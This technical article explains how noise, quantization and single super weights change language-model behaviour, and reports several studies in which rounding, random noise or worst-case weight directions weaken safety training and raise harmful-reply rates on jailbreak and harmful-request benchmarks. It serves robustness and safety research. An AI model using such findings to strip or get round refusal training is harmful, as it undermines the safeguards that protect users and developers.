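# How small changes to weights and numerical precision affect the behaviour of language models

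## Weights, number formats and how a small change is measured

A large language model is a program that predicts text by doing arithmetic on billions of stored numbers called weights. During training, the developer runs the model over a large body of text, measures how badly it predicted each next piece, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The weights often change again after training. People round them so that the model fits in the memory of a laptop or a phone, and failing hardware corrupts a few of them. Some software leaves the weights alone but rounds the intermediate results of the arithmetic differently from the developer's software. Any such change, to the weights or to the arithmetic that uses them, is called a perturbation.

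The effect of a perturbation is hard to predict. A trained model is software, and one wrong character can stop a computer program from running, but the model's behaviour comes from sums over so many numbers that no single one would seem to matter. This is a practical problem because people often run a copy of a model that nobody tested. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, notes that chat models on phones and laptops are usually heavily rounded copies of the model that the developer evaluated, and that a third party often makes the copy with a single command.

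### From weights to the next token

A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Almost every current language model is a transformer, a design that keeps one vector (a list of numbers) for each token in the text so far. The vector has hundreds of numbers in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. It starts as the token's entry in a table of learned vectors, then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers.

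A layer has two parts. The attention block brings in information from other tokens: it compares the current token's vector with the vectors of the tokens up to that point, turns the comparisons into shares that sum to one, and adds up transformed copies of those vectors in these proportions. The feed-forward block then works on each token's vector separately. In the version most widely used today, which *Prox* (2026) sets out, it computes

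FFN(x) = (x·W_up ⊙ SiLU(x·W_gate)) · W_down

Here x is the vector, the three W's are weight matrices, ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. The up and gate projections each turn x into a longer vector. The down projection returns the result to the length of the residual stream so that the layer can add it, and any error in the down projection is therefore added directly to the stream.

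After the last layer the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by one more matrix, the unembedding, to get one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, show that each attention and feed-forward block contributes its own term to every logit, because the stream is a sum and the final multiplication preserves sums. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities:

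p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Adding the same number to every logit cancels out of this fraction, so only the gaps between logits matter.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the two usual ways of picking a token from these probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Random sampling draws a token according to the probabilities, so repeated runs on the same prompt can differ. Either way, the software appends the token to the text and runs the model again to get the next one.

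Under greedy decoding, a perturbation can move the logits without changing the text, as long as the same token keeps the highest logit at each step. Whether the choice changes depends on the margin, the gap between the scores of the chosen option and the runner-up. Suppose the two highest logits are 5.0 and 4.8. The margin is 0.2, and the leading token is about 1.2 times as probable as the runner-up. A perturbation that lowers the first logit by 0.15 and raises the second by 0.1 reverses their order. If the logits were 8.0 and 4.8, the same perturbation would not change the text. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Almeida Felicio, 2026) measures the margin as a difference of log-probabilities, which equals the gap between the logits. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) instead subtracts the probabilities of the two best answer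 options, so figures from the two papers are not on the same scale.

Each step takes the earlier output as its input, so a single corrupted token can make everything after it drift, as *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) describes. Something similar happens within a single pass through the layers. Elhage and colleagues observe that information in the residual stream persists unless a later layer actively removes it, and the same should be true of errors.

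### How a computer stores a weight

Most weights begin as floating-point numbers, a binary form of scientific notation. One bit holds the sign. A group of bits holds the exponent, which fixes the rough size of the number, and the remaining bits hold the fraction, which places it between one power of two and the next. For bf16, the commonest format in training, *ZipCCL* (2026) gives the value as

(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × 1.fraction

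For example, −0.75 is −1 × 2^(−1) × 1.5, so its sign bit is 1, its exponent field is 126 and its fraction is one half.

Extra exponent bits widen the range of numbers a format can hold, and extra fraction bits reduce the gaps between those numbers. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares the range and precision of the two 16-bit formats, fp16 and bf16. *Reliable Evaluation Protocol for Low-Precision Retrieval* (2025) gives their layouts alongside that of fp32.

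| Format | Sign bits | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Next number above 1 | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 1 | 8 | 23 | 1.00000012 | about 3.4 × 10^38 |
| fp16 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 1.00098 | about 6.6 × 10^4 |
| bf16 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 1.0078 | about 3.4 × 10^38 |

The gap between neighbouring representable values grows with the size of the number. In bf16, the next value after 1 is 0.0078 away, and the next value after 64 is 0.5 away. Yuan and colleagues store 1.00012 in fp32, fp16 and bf16. The fp32 result is within 0.00000005 of the original number, while fp16 and bf16 both round it to exactly 1.0. Experiments on further rounding usually treat the bf16 copy of a model as the original, although it may itself be a rounded version of values that the developer kept in fp32 during training.

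Integer formats have no exponent. An 8-bit integer (int8) can take 256 values and a 4-bit integer (int4) only 16, at even intervals, so the software must store something extra to turn the integers back into weights. This is the usual form of quantization, the practice of storing weights with fewer bits by rounding each to one of a few allowed values. The documentation of MLX, a software library for running models on Apple's chips, gives a typical recipe. The software takes the weights in groups and computes for each group

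step = (largest weight − smallest weight) / (2^b − 1)

stored integer = round((weight − smallest weight) / step)

where b is the number of bits. To use a weight later, it multiplies the integer by the step and adds the smallest weight back on.

If the weights in a group run from −0.8 to 0.7, four bits give 16 levels with 15 gaps between them. The step is 1.5 / 15 = 0.1, so rounding moves no weight by more than half a step, or 0.05. A weight of 0.03 becomes 0. Adding one outlier of 7.2 to the group widens the range to 8.0, the step to 0.53 and the largest possible error to 0.27. The weight of 0.03 then becomes 0.27, about nine times its true value, and all the original weights round to only four levels.

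An outlier coarsens the step only for its own group, so smaller groups limit the harm, but they take more memory. MLX puts 64 weights in a group by default and stores a step and a smallest value for each group. These two numbers take 16 bits each, which adds half a bit per weight, so Kaya counts 4.5 bits per weight for a "4-bit" model in this format. With groups of 32, the count is 5.0.

The rounding error of a quantized weight is the difference between it and the original weight. A build is one particular quantized copy of a model. Two builds with the same number of bits per weight can have quite different rounding errors, because quantization methods differ in how they group the weights, which values, or levels, they allow, and how they choose a level for each weight. MXFP4, for example, is a 4-bit format with unevenly spaced levels, like those of a very short floating-point number.

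### Four senses of "small"

An engineer who calls a perturbation small may mean that it changes few weights, changes few bits, has a low norm, or only slightly lowers the likelihood the model assigns to text. A perturbation can easily be small by one of these measures and large by another.

The number of weights changed is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour will change. Rounding a whole model to 8 bits alters nearly every weight, yet Kaya found that it left the likelihood of reference text almost unchanged in three chat models. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama-7B, which has seven billion weights, no longer produced coherent text after a single weight was set to zero. The number of bits changed is an equally poor guide, since flipping the last fraction bit of a bf16 weight of 0.75 changes it to 0.754, while flipping the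 top exponent bit changes it to about 2.6 × 10^38.

The norm at least accounts for how far each weight moved. It is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Moving 10,000 weights by 0.01 each gives a norm of 1, and so does moving one weight by 1. In the quantization example, if the rounding errors are spread evenly over half a step on either side of zero, their norm for a group of 64 weights is about 0.23 without the outlier and about 1.2 with it.

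But the norm leaves out the direction of the change. Suppose one output of a layer is a sum over 4,096 weights, each multiplied by an input of 1, and every weight is off by 0.001. The output is off by 4.1 if all the errors are positive, but typically by only about 0.06 if their signs are random, because most of the error cancels. The norm of the perturbation is 0.064 in both cases, so a low norm alone cannot rule out a large effect. The difference in a trained model could be smaller or larger than in this example, because real inputs are not all 1 and real rounding errors are not purely random.

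Loss of likelihood is a different sort of measure, because it concerns a consequence of the change. The tester gives the model a reference text, notes the probability that it assigned to each token that actually came next, and averages the negative logarithms of these probabilities. Perplexity is e raised to that average:

perplexity = exp(average of −log p)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, and lower is better. On the harmless replies that Kaya used as reference text, 4-bit rounding raised the average negative log-probability per token by 0.144 for the chat model Qwen2.5-3B and by 0.038 for Llama-3.2-3B, which multiplies their perplexity by about 1.15 and 1.04 respectively.

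Perplexity can hide changes in a model because it averages over tokens. Dutta and colleagues point out that lower probabilities on some tokens can offset higher ones on others. If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and its perturbed copy gives them 0.25 and 1.0, the perplexity is 2 both times, though the two models disagree about both tokens. In a more worrying case from Kaya, a copy of Llama-3.2-3B with only half of the 4-bit rounding error lost 0.005 in average log-likelihood per token, which an ordinary perplexity check would probably miss. However, the copy complied 5.8 percentage points less often with jailbreak prompts, which are requests worded to get round a model's refusals.

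### Measuring what happened to behaviour

Task accuracy is the share of test questions that a model answers correctly. Dutta and colleagues class accuracy and perplexity as capability metrics, which grade a single model. They argue that a compressed copy also needs distance metrics, which compare its answers with the original's, because users expect the copy to behave like the original, and a different model with the same score would not do so.

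The simplest distance metric counts decision flips, which are individual answers or choices that differ between the original and the perturbed model. Papers define these flips differently. Almeida Felicio counts every position in a text where the most probable token changes. Dutta and colleagues count only answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They report that also counting changes from one wrong answer to another on multiple-choice tests would raise their figures by 20 to 40 percent.

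A refusal is a reply in which the model declines to do what the user asked. A model that has only learned to predict text does not reliably decline requests, so developers add safety training, a further round of training on examples and ratings that favour declining harmful requests. Refusal then depends on the same weights as grammar and arithmetic, and a perturbation of those weights can disturb all of them. Kaya cites earlier work which found that refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens of a reply. A flip among those tokens can therefore determine whether the model refuses.

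The refusal rate is the share of prompts that a model refuses. Kaya uses a second language model to label the replies and checks part of the results against human labels. One of the four possible labels is "incoherent", because a badly damaged model may fail to help with a harmful request simply by producing nonsense. Kaya also tests harmless requests, because a model that declined everything would have a perfect refusal rate on harmful requests but be useless.

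Two numbers describe how a build's labels differ from the original's. Churn is the share of prompts whose label differs, in either direction. Shift is the net difference in the rate. Imagine ten harmful requests, with R for a refusal and A for an answer:

| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | R | R | R | R | R | R | A | A | A | A |
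| Build | R | R | R | R | A | A | R | R | A | A |

Both models refuse six prompts out of ten, so the shift is zero. But the build answers prompts 5 and 6, which the original refused, and refuses prompts 7 and 8, which the original answered. Four labels out of ten have changed, a churn of 40 percent. In general, if a prompts out of n go from refusal to answer and b go from answer to refusal, then

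churn = (a + b) / n

shift in the refusal rate = (b − a) / n

The shift can never be larger than the churn, and it can be far smaller. In Kaya's 8-bit build of Llama-3.2-3B, the judge's label changed on 10.1 percent of prompts, but the rate of harmful output moved by 1.2 points, too little to distinguish from zero. The 8-bit build answered dozens of requests that the original refused, but about as many changed in the other direction, so the newly answered requests alone don't show that rounding weakened the model's safety training. Churn matters to someone who needs the same reply to the same prompt every time, but the shift is the better measure of a build's overall risk.

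During training, if a flaw in the arithmetic makes predictions worse, later weight adjustments can partly compensate for it. After training, that correction stops, and the finished model can tolerate errors only to the extent that they cancel in sums or its margins are wide enough to absorb the rest. Is that enough to keep errors made after training small?

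## Random noise and worst-case changes of equal size

Whether errors cancel depends on their direction. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared two changes of the same norm to the same chat models, one random and one in the most damaging direction a search could find. The models had seven to eight billion weights. Moderate random noise barely changed their scores on standard tests, while the worst-case change of the same norm eliminated every ability tested.

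### Test scores under noise and along the worst-case direction

Chen and colleagues made the random change by drawing one number per weight from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, multiplying each number by a small factor α, and adding the result to the weight. The typical change in a single weight is therefore α. They did this to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-8B-2410 and gave the noisy copies four tests: MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects; GSM8K, school mathematics problems; HumanEval, short programming tasks; and AdvBench, harmful requests on which a safe reply scores 1.

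For Qwen2.5-7B, the AdvBench score stayed at a perfect 1 up to α = 0.001. The mathematics score stayed at 0.84 and the MMLU score at 0.76 up to α = 0.0015. The programming score changed as follows:

| α | 0 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval score | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0 |

Chen and colleagues call the flat region a basin. Near its edge, the programming score had already dropped 14 points by α = 0.004, and it fell to zero by α = 0.006. Even within the basin, the noise has a substantial norm. The norm of independent noise is about α times the square root of the number of weights, so in a model with seven billion weights, α = 0.001 gives a norm of about 84.

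Even under greedy decoding, the noisy copies inside the basin often worded their answers differently but still reached the right result. Comparing the outputs of two copies could therefore reveal many differences at a noise level where the test scores show none. When Chen and colleagues used a test based on likelihood instead, they found a smooth curve with no flat floor.

The width of the basin varied between models and abilities. In the Qwen2.5 family, the 0.5-billion-weight model had no clear flat region, and the 32-billion-weight model's basin was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion-weight model's. The Mistral model stopped giving safe replies at much lower noise than it lost its general ability. In the Llama and Qwen models, safe replies and general ability failed at about the same noise level, and programming failed at a lower one.

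Chen and colleagues also checked that their random directions were typical. They sampled repeatedly and calculated, with 99 percent confidence, that more than 90 percent of all directions leave the AdvBench score of Qwen2.5-7B unchanged. The paper gives the noise level for this result as 0.01, which is hard to reconcile with the score staying at 1 only up to 0.001. The paper also gives another value as 0.03 in one place and 0.003 in another, so 0.01 may be a typo for 0.001.

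The paper defines the worst-case direction δ* as

δ* = the δ that maximises L(θ + αδ), subject to ‖δ‖² = E‖N(0, I)‖² = d

Here θ is the list of original weights, L is a loss that rises as the test score falls, and d is the number of weights. The constraint gives δ the same squared norm that a random Gaussian direction has on average, so equal α means equal norm in the two experiments. Chen and colleagues searched for δ* in small steps that each increased the loss, and reset the norm of δ after every step.

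Performance appears to drop abruptly. At the smallest distance plotted, all three models had already lost all four abilities, and their curves overlap at the maximum loss. The search may have missed the worst direction, but that direction would do at least as much damage. The plot does not show exactly where the drop happens, because it happens before the first plotted distance.

The distance between a chat model and its base model gives a better idea of how small a weight change can remove safety training. Chen and colleagues found that the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B differs from the base model, which has not had chat or safety training, by a norm of 26. Reversing that change would undo all of this training. Random noise at α = 0.003 had a norm of 251, nearly ten times as large, yet left at least 90 percent of the AdvBench replies safe.

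### Why a random change does so little

Take any single output of the model, such as the margin between the first token of a refusal and its nearest rival. The gradient g of that output has one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the output changes as that weight increases. For a small perturbation δ, the change in the output is approximately the dot product of the two:

change ≈ g · δ = ‖g‖ × ‖δ‖ × cos(g, δ)

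The cosine is 1 if the perturbation points along the gradient, −1 if it points the opposite way and 0 if the two are at right angles. An attacker can choose a perturbation with a cosine of 1 or −1, but a random perturbation nearly always has a cosine close to 0. The squares of a random unit vector's d components add up to one, so each square averages 1/d and each component is typically about 1/√d in size. The same is true of the vector's component along any other fixed direction, so its cosine with the gradient is also typically about 1/√d, which is about 1/84,000 for a model with seven billion weights.

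Noise with a norm of 251 therefore moves the weights by only about 251/84,000 = 0.003 along the gradient, which is no more than it moves a single weight. Nearly all of the noise is in directions with no first-order effect on this output. If such noise typically shifts a margin by 0.01, a perturbation of the same norm along the gradient would shift it by 840 according to the formula. No real margin is that wide, and the formula becomes inaccurate long before the shift is that large, but the difference between 0.01 and 840 explains why two changes of equal norm can have such different results.

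For the average loss over a large body of text, the first-order term is less important, because training has pushed the gradient of that loss towards zero. The next term depends on curvature:

change in loss ≈ g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

H is the Hessian, a d × d matrix that records how the slope of the loss with respect to each weight changes as each weight changes. Its d eigenvectors are directions at right angles to one another, and each one's eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss in that direction. The loss rises steeply on both sides in directions with large eigenvalues and is almost flat in directions with eigenvalues near zero.

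Suppose the noise is independent for each weight, with mean 0 and variance σ². The first-order term then averages to zero, because positive and negative shifts are equally likely. So do all the parts of the second-order term that multiply the noise on two different weights. What remains is

expected change from noise ≈ ½ σ² × trace(H)

where the trace is the sum of all the eigenvalues. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) contains the same derivation for noise proportional to the size of each weight. For a perturbation of norm r along the eigenvector with the greatest curvature, the second-order cost is instead

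worst-case change ≈ ½ r² × largest eigenvalue

*How the Hessian-Spectrum of Neural Networks Depends on Data* (2026) interprets the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at a minimum of the loss as a measure of the worst-case effect of a small weight change, and the trace as a measure of the effect of small random noise. If r is the norm of the worst-case change, d is the number of weights and σ² is the variance of the noise in each weight, the two changes have the same expected squared norm when r² = dσ². The noise then raises the loss on average by ½ r² times the average eigenvalue, while the worst-case change raises it by ½ r² times the largest. If the loss curves sharply in a few directions and is almost flat in billions of others, the largest eigenvalue can be many thousands of times the average.

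This ratio is hard to measure in a large model. According to *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026), computing the true eigenvalues is infeasible for models with billions of weights, so the paper estimates the sharpest curvature by perturbing the weights. In Pythia-14m, which is small enough for an exact calculation, the estimate closely followed the true largest eigenvalue throughout pre-training.

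The second-order formula also fails if the noise is too large. It predicts that doubling the noise quadruples the rise in loss, which can be checked against a table in the paper by Chen and colleagues. They trained a version of GPT-2 with 127 million weights, added noise and recorded the loss, which was 3.05 before the noise was added. The last column below shows the formula's prediction, calculated by scaling the measured rise at α = 0.01 in proportion to α².

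| α | Measured rise in loss | Rise predicted by α² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.010 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.015 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 0.020 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| 0.030 | 3.03 | 0.72 |

The formula is accurate up to about 0.01 but increasingly underestimates the damage above that, and at 0.03 the actual damage is more than four times the prediction. In the range where the formula is accurate, the measured rise implies an average eigenvalue of about 0.000013. If the largest eigenvalue were 10, a purely illustrative figure, a worst-case perturbation with a norm of 0.13 would do as much damage as random noise with a norm of 113.

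The curvature explanation has two further limits. First, a trained model is not exactly at a minimum, and Chen and colleagues note that some eigenvalues are probably negative, so positive and negative curvature can partly cancel in the trace. Second, curvature explains why random and worst-case changes differ in effect, but not the shape of the sudden drop in performance, because a smooth expansion cannot describe the jump that occurs when a margin reaches zero and a greedy choice flips.

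A model's tolerance of noise does give some protection against other changes, though very little. Chen and colleagues consider the average score of many copies of a model, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on its weights, and apply a known theorem. Moving the weights by Δ in any direction, including the worst, changes that average by at most

‖Δ‖ / (√(2π) × σ)

for a test scored between 0 and 1. With σ = 0.003, this limit reaches 1, and so guarantees nothing, at a norm of about 0.0075. Using a tighter version of the theorem, they list a guaranteed radius of about 0.01. The noise that the model tolerates has a norm of 251, some 25,000 times as large. A noise test covers a long distance in total but only a short distance in each particular direction.

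Random noise is a more natural starting point than the worst case for estimating the effect of an accidental error, because such an error is not chosen to do the most damage. The estimate will be too low if the errors follow a pattern that strongly affects the output, as they could when the same faulty operation runs in every layer.

### Refusal under random noise

The idea of a basin comes from earlier work on refusal. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) moved the weights of four chat models (Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-3-8B-instruct, Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.2 and Vicuna-7B-v1.5) along random directions. They scaled the noise separately for each layer, so a setting of 0.1 moves each layer by a tenth of its norm. At each of 20 steps, they gave the model the first 80 AdvBench requests and counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack.

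All four models kept refusing when their weights stayed close to the original values. Further out, refusal collapsed abruptly, which Peng and colleagues compare to a step function, although the replies remained fluent. They named the region where the models kept refusing a "safety basin". They gave no figure for its width, but they found the models completely broken once the noise exceeded half the norm of the weights, so the edge lies within that distance. Larger models had wider basins.

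They also computed an average over random settings between −0.5 and 0.5, on a scale where 100 means every copy refused every request. Vicuna scored 77, Mistral 82 and Llama-2 85. Llama-3 scored 90 when given Llama-2's system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's message. The average leaves out copies that refused nothing, so it reflects how reliably a model refuses inside the basin more than how far the basin extends.

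On three subjects from MMLU, by contrast, performance was best at the original weights and declined gradually as the weights changed. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to scoring. They marked each finished answer right or wrong, whereas they say Peng and colleagues measured capability by likelihood, which changes smoothly.

The result for refusal also depends on the prompt. Without its default system prompt, an earlier version of the Mistral model scored 21 instead of 74. Slightly perturbed copies of Llama-2 and Vicuna could resist jailbreak prompts that had worked on the originals, which is the opposite of the usual pattern. For Llama-2, though, this evidence comes from six prompts, four of which had worked on the unperturbed model.

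A basin can be wider in some directions than in others. *AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defined an "alignment direction" as the difference in weights between an aligned model and its unaligned counterpart. The model stayed safe when its weights moved far along this direction, but quickly became unsafe when they moved a little in the direction produced by training on harmful examples. The paper concludes that changes at right angles to the alignment direction are dangerous. This can be true only of particular directions, because a random direction is also almost exactly at right angles to any fixed direction, and Peng and colleagues found that models could move some way along random directions safely. Refusal may be sensitive to particular directions of weight change because it depends heavily on one direction in the model's activations, the refusal direction.

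Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, report results that seem to contradict the safety basin. They added Gaussian noise to every weight of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct and gave the noisy copies harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set. Three automatic methods judged the replies: HarmBench's own classifier, a safety classifier called Llama Guard 3, and a check for refusal phrases at the start of the reply. The results for Llama-3 were:

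| Noise scale σ | Perplexity | Accuracy on 11 ordinary tasks | Harmful, HarmBench classifier | Harmful, Llama Guard 3 | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.3 | 67.8% | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 1 | 10.4 | 64.9% | 14.7% | 11.0% | 16.3% |
| 1.5 | 13.9 | 62.3% | 15.7% | 15.3% | 21.7% |
| 2 | 20.8 | 59.9% | 16.7% | 22.3% | 28.3% |

All three measures of harm rise with the noise, but the first increase is small. The rates differ by multiples of 1/300, which suggests 300 requests, so the increase from 10.7 to 14.7 percent is about 12 replies.

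The noise level explains part of the disagreement. The scale σ cannot be the raw standard deviation, because noise of size 1 would be far larger than the model's weights, which are mostly a few hundredths. If σ is in thousandths, the levels from 1 to 2 begin where the AdvBench score of Qwen2.5-7B stopped being perfectly flat. The fall in competence is also consistent with noise beyond the flat region, since even the weakest noise raised perplexity by a quarter and lowered accuracy by three points.

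The choice of requests is a more likely reason for the difference than the choice of models, since Llama-3-8B-Instruct appears in both studies and had the highest safety score of the four models that Peng and colleagues compared. Without noise, Llama-3 complied with 0.4 percent of the full AdvBench list in their test, compared with roughly 8 to 13 percent of the HarmBench requests in the test by Liu and colleagues. HarmBench probably contains more requests on which the model is close to undecided, and weak noise would change its responses to those first. Peng and colleagues could also have missed a rise of a few points, since they used 80 requests and moved the weights in steps of about a twentieth of their norm.

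The two findings are therefore compatible. Noise can gradually weaken refusal of borderline requests well before it ends refusal of blatant ones. Another result from Liu and colleagues supports this reading. Noise at σ = 2 raised Llama-3's rate of harmful replies on the Llama Guard measure by 14 points before additional safety training, and by 5 points after 100 steps of it. The extra training presumably widened the margins in favour of refusal.

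The evidence that noise weakened refusal is less clear for Qwen2. At σ = 2, the Llama Guard rate rose from 30.7 to 39.0 percent, but the rate from HarmBench's classifier fell from 29.7 to 24.9 percent. Perplexity had nearly tripled, so the noisy model may have refused less often but answered harmful requests less competently. Liu and colleagues also rounded Qwen2's weights and activations to 4 bits, which drove its perplexity above 3,000. The check for refusal phrases then counted every reply as harmful and HarmBench's classifier counted none, as one would expect if the model were producing gibberish.

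Rounding only the weights of Llama-3 to 4 bits raised perplexity to 9.0, a smaller increase than the weakest noise caused. But the harmful rate, as measured by HarmBench's classifier, reached 21.0 percent, higher than under the strongest noise in the table. The same rounding slightly lowered the harmful rate for Qwen2. Rounding errors evidently do not always act like random noise, which is why Kaya compared rounding with noise matched to a quantizer's error.

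### Longer pre-training and sensitivity to noise

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that extending pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, makes the weights more fragile. The researchers trained models with 15 to 90 million weights on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens. They then added Gaussian noise, scaled to the spread of the initial weights, and measured perplexity on web text of the kind used in training.

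At any fixed noise level, the rise in perplexity grew with the length of pre-training. The original models kept improving, so at first the noisy copies improved too. Eventually the growing sensitivity outweighed the improvement, and further training made the noisy copies worse. This happened earlier when the noise was stronger.

Chen and colleagues found the opposite in their small GPT-2 model, whose basin widened during pre-training. The two experiments may cover different stretches of training, and a basin could widen early and narrow later. Chen and colleagues trained for about 160 tokens per weight, eight times the standard recommendation of about 20 that Springer and colleagues cite for efficient use of computing power. For a 30-million-weight model, Springer and colleagues studied a range from about 130 to over 4,000 tokens per weight, which starts roughly where Chen's experiment ends.

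The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight adjustment, is another possible reason. It usually changes during a run, so checkpoints from the same run differ in more than the number of tokens they were trained on. Springer and colleagues removed this difference by training a separate model for each length and lowering the learning rate to zero in each run. Their experiment therefore isolates the effect of training length better, but it covers only very small models.

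For larger models, the evidence comes from fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) rather than random noise. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned versions of OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion weights, to follow instructions. The version pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens scored 2 to 3 percent worse on several tests than one pre-trained on 2.3 trillion, even though it had been better before fine-tuning. They found no such decline in OLMo-7B up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per weight, compared with about 3,000 for OLMo-1B. Llama-3-8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per weight.

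Training can also make a model less sensitive. Chen and colleagues trained a second copy of their GPT-2 model with fresh noise on its weights at every step, so that it learned to predict text despite the noise. At α = 0.03, its loss rose by 0.25, compared with 3.03 for the ordinary copy. Without noise, its loss was slightly higher than the ordinary copy's, at 3.11 instead of 3.05.

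## Single weights on which coherent text depends

The random noise that barely affected Qwen2.5-7B in the tests by Chen and colleagues had a norm of 84, but it moved each weight by only about 0.001. A far smaller change can destroy a model if all of it falls on one weight. The best-known example is the super weight that Yu and colleagues found in Llama-7B, an early open model from Meta. They set this weight to zero, then measured the model's perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and ran seven standard tests with no worked examples in the prompt. In one of these tests, Lambada, the model has to predict the last word of a passage.

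| Llama-7B | Average accuracy | Lambada accuracy | WikiText-2 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.1% | 73.5% | 5.67 |
| 7,000 other large weights removed | 69.2% | 69.9% | 6.08 |
| Super weight removed | 35.1% | 0.5% | 1,211 |
| Super weight removed, its large output restored | 50.1% | 12.8% | 721 |

Guessing would score about 30 percent on average, so the model without its super weight did little better than chance. Removing 7,000 other outliers, some of them larger than the super weight, lowered the score by less than one point.

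### How one weight comes to dominate an output

The super weight is in the down projection of an early feed-forward block. The down projection computes each of its outputs as a weighted sum of its inputs:

y_j = Σ_k x_k · w_jk

In Llama-7B this sum has about 11,000 terms, and normally no single term matters much. But the super weight multiplies an input far larger than the others, usually while the model is processing the first token of the text. Suppose ordinary inputs are about 0.1 and ordinary weights about 0.02, with random signs. The 11,000 products then add up to roughly 0.2. If one input is 300 and its weight is 2, their product is 600, and the other terms change the output by only a fraction of a percent. Yu and colleagues call this output the super activation, and other papers call such values massive activations.

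The large input comes from the previous step, where the block multiplies the output of the up projection by the output of the gate. When the gate's output is large and positive, doubling the vector x doubles both factors and so quadruples the product. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) attributes massive activations to this squaring effect in a few early blocks, which strongly amplify any token whose vector lines up with a particular direction. A single entry of the vector may be enough to trigger it. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers fed random vectors into the responsible block of one model. The block's output became massive when they moved the largest value into entry 894, but not into other entries. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) reports similar spikes in a model without a gate, so the gate is not essential. That model's activation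 function zeroed negative numbers and amplified large positive ones, which seems to have had the same effect.

The model then adds the block's output to the residual stream. Later layers add their own outputs, but the super activation stays in the same entry of the vector at the same size through the rest of Llama-7B. Setting the super weight to zero reduced the super activation by 75 percent.

Removing the super weight raises the probabilities of stopwords in the model's output. Stopwords are common words and punctuation marks that carry little meaning. Over 500 Lambada prompts, the probability of "the" roughly doubled, while that of a full stop rose fivefold and that of a comma tenfold. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the original model assigned "cold" a probability of 81.4 percent. Without the super weight, its first choice was "the", at 9.0 percent. The experiment shows that the super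 weight keeps stopwords unlikely, but not how the super activation affects the logits.

Yu and colleagues also restored the super activation while leaving the super weight at zero, which recovered about 42 percent of the lost accuracy. The rest of the loss presumably comes from other tokens, because the super weight contributes to the same output entry for every token. The true recovery may be smaller, because the restored model's scores on two of the seven tests match the original's to the second decimal place. This is unlikely to happen by chance and could be a copying error. On the other five tests, the recovery was 31 percent.

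### A small error in the super weight

Setting a weight to zero is a 100 percent error, so Yu and colleagues also tested other changes by multiplying the super weight by factors from 0 to 3. In each of four models, a factor above 1 slightly improved average accuracy, by 0.39 points for Llama-7B and at most 0.10 for the others. They chose the best factor on the same tests that they used to report the gain, so gains this small may be due to chance. Still, some increase in the super weight evidently does no harm, so the weight need not have exactly its trained value, even though the model collapses when it is set to zero.

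Part of the reason is probably that each block rescales its input before using it, by dividing every entry by the square root of the average squared entry. Take a vector with 4,096 entries, one of which is a spike of 1,000 while the rest have size 1. The table shows what the next block receives if the spike changes:

| Spike before rescaling | Spike after rescaling | Other entries after rescaling |
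|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 64.0 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 63.9 | 0.06 |
| 900 | 63.8 | 0.07 |
| 250 | 62.0 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

An error of 10 percent in the super weight would change the spike to about 900 or 1,100, and the next block would receive nearly the same vector. A 75 percent reduction in the spike, like the one in Llama-7B, would make all the other entries in that vector four times as large. These numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest why small relative errors matter so little here.

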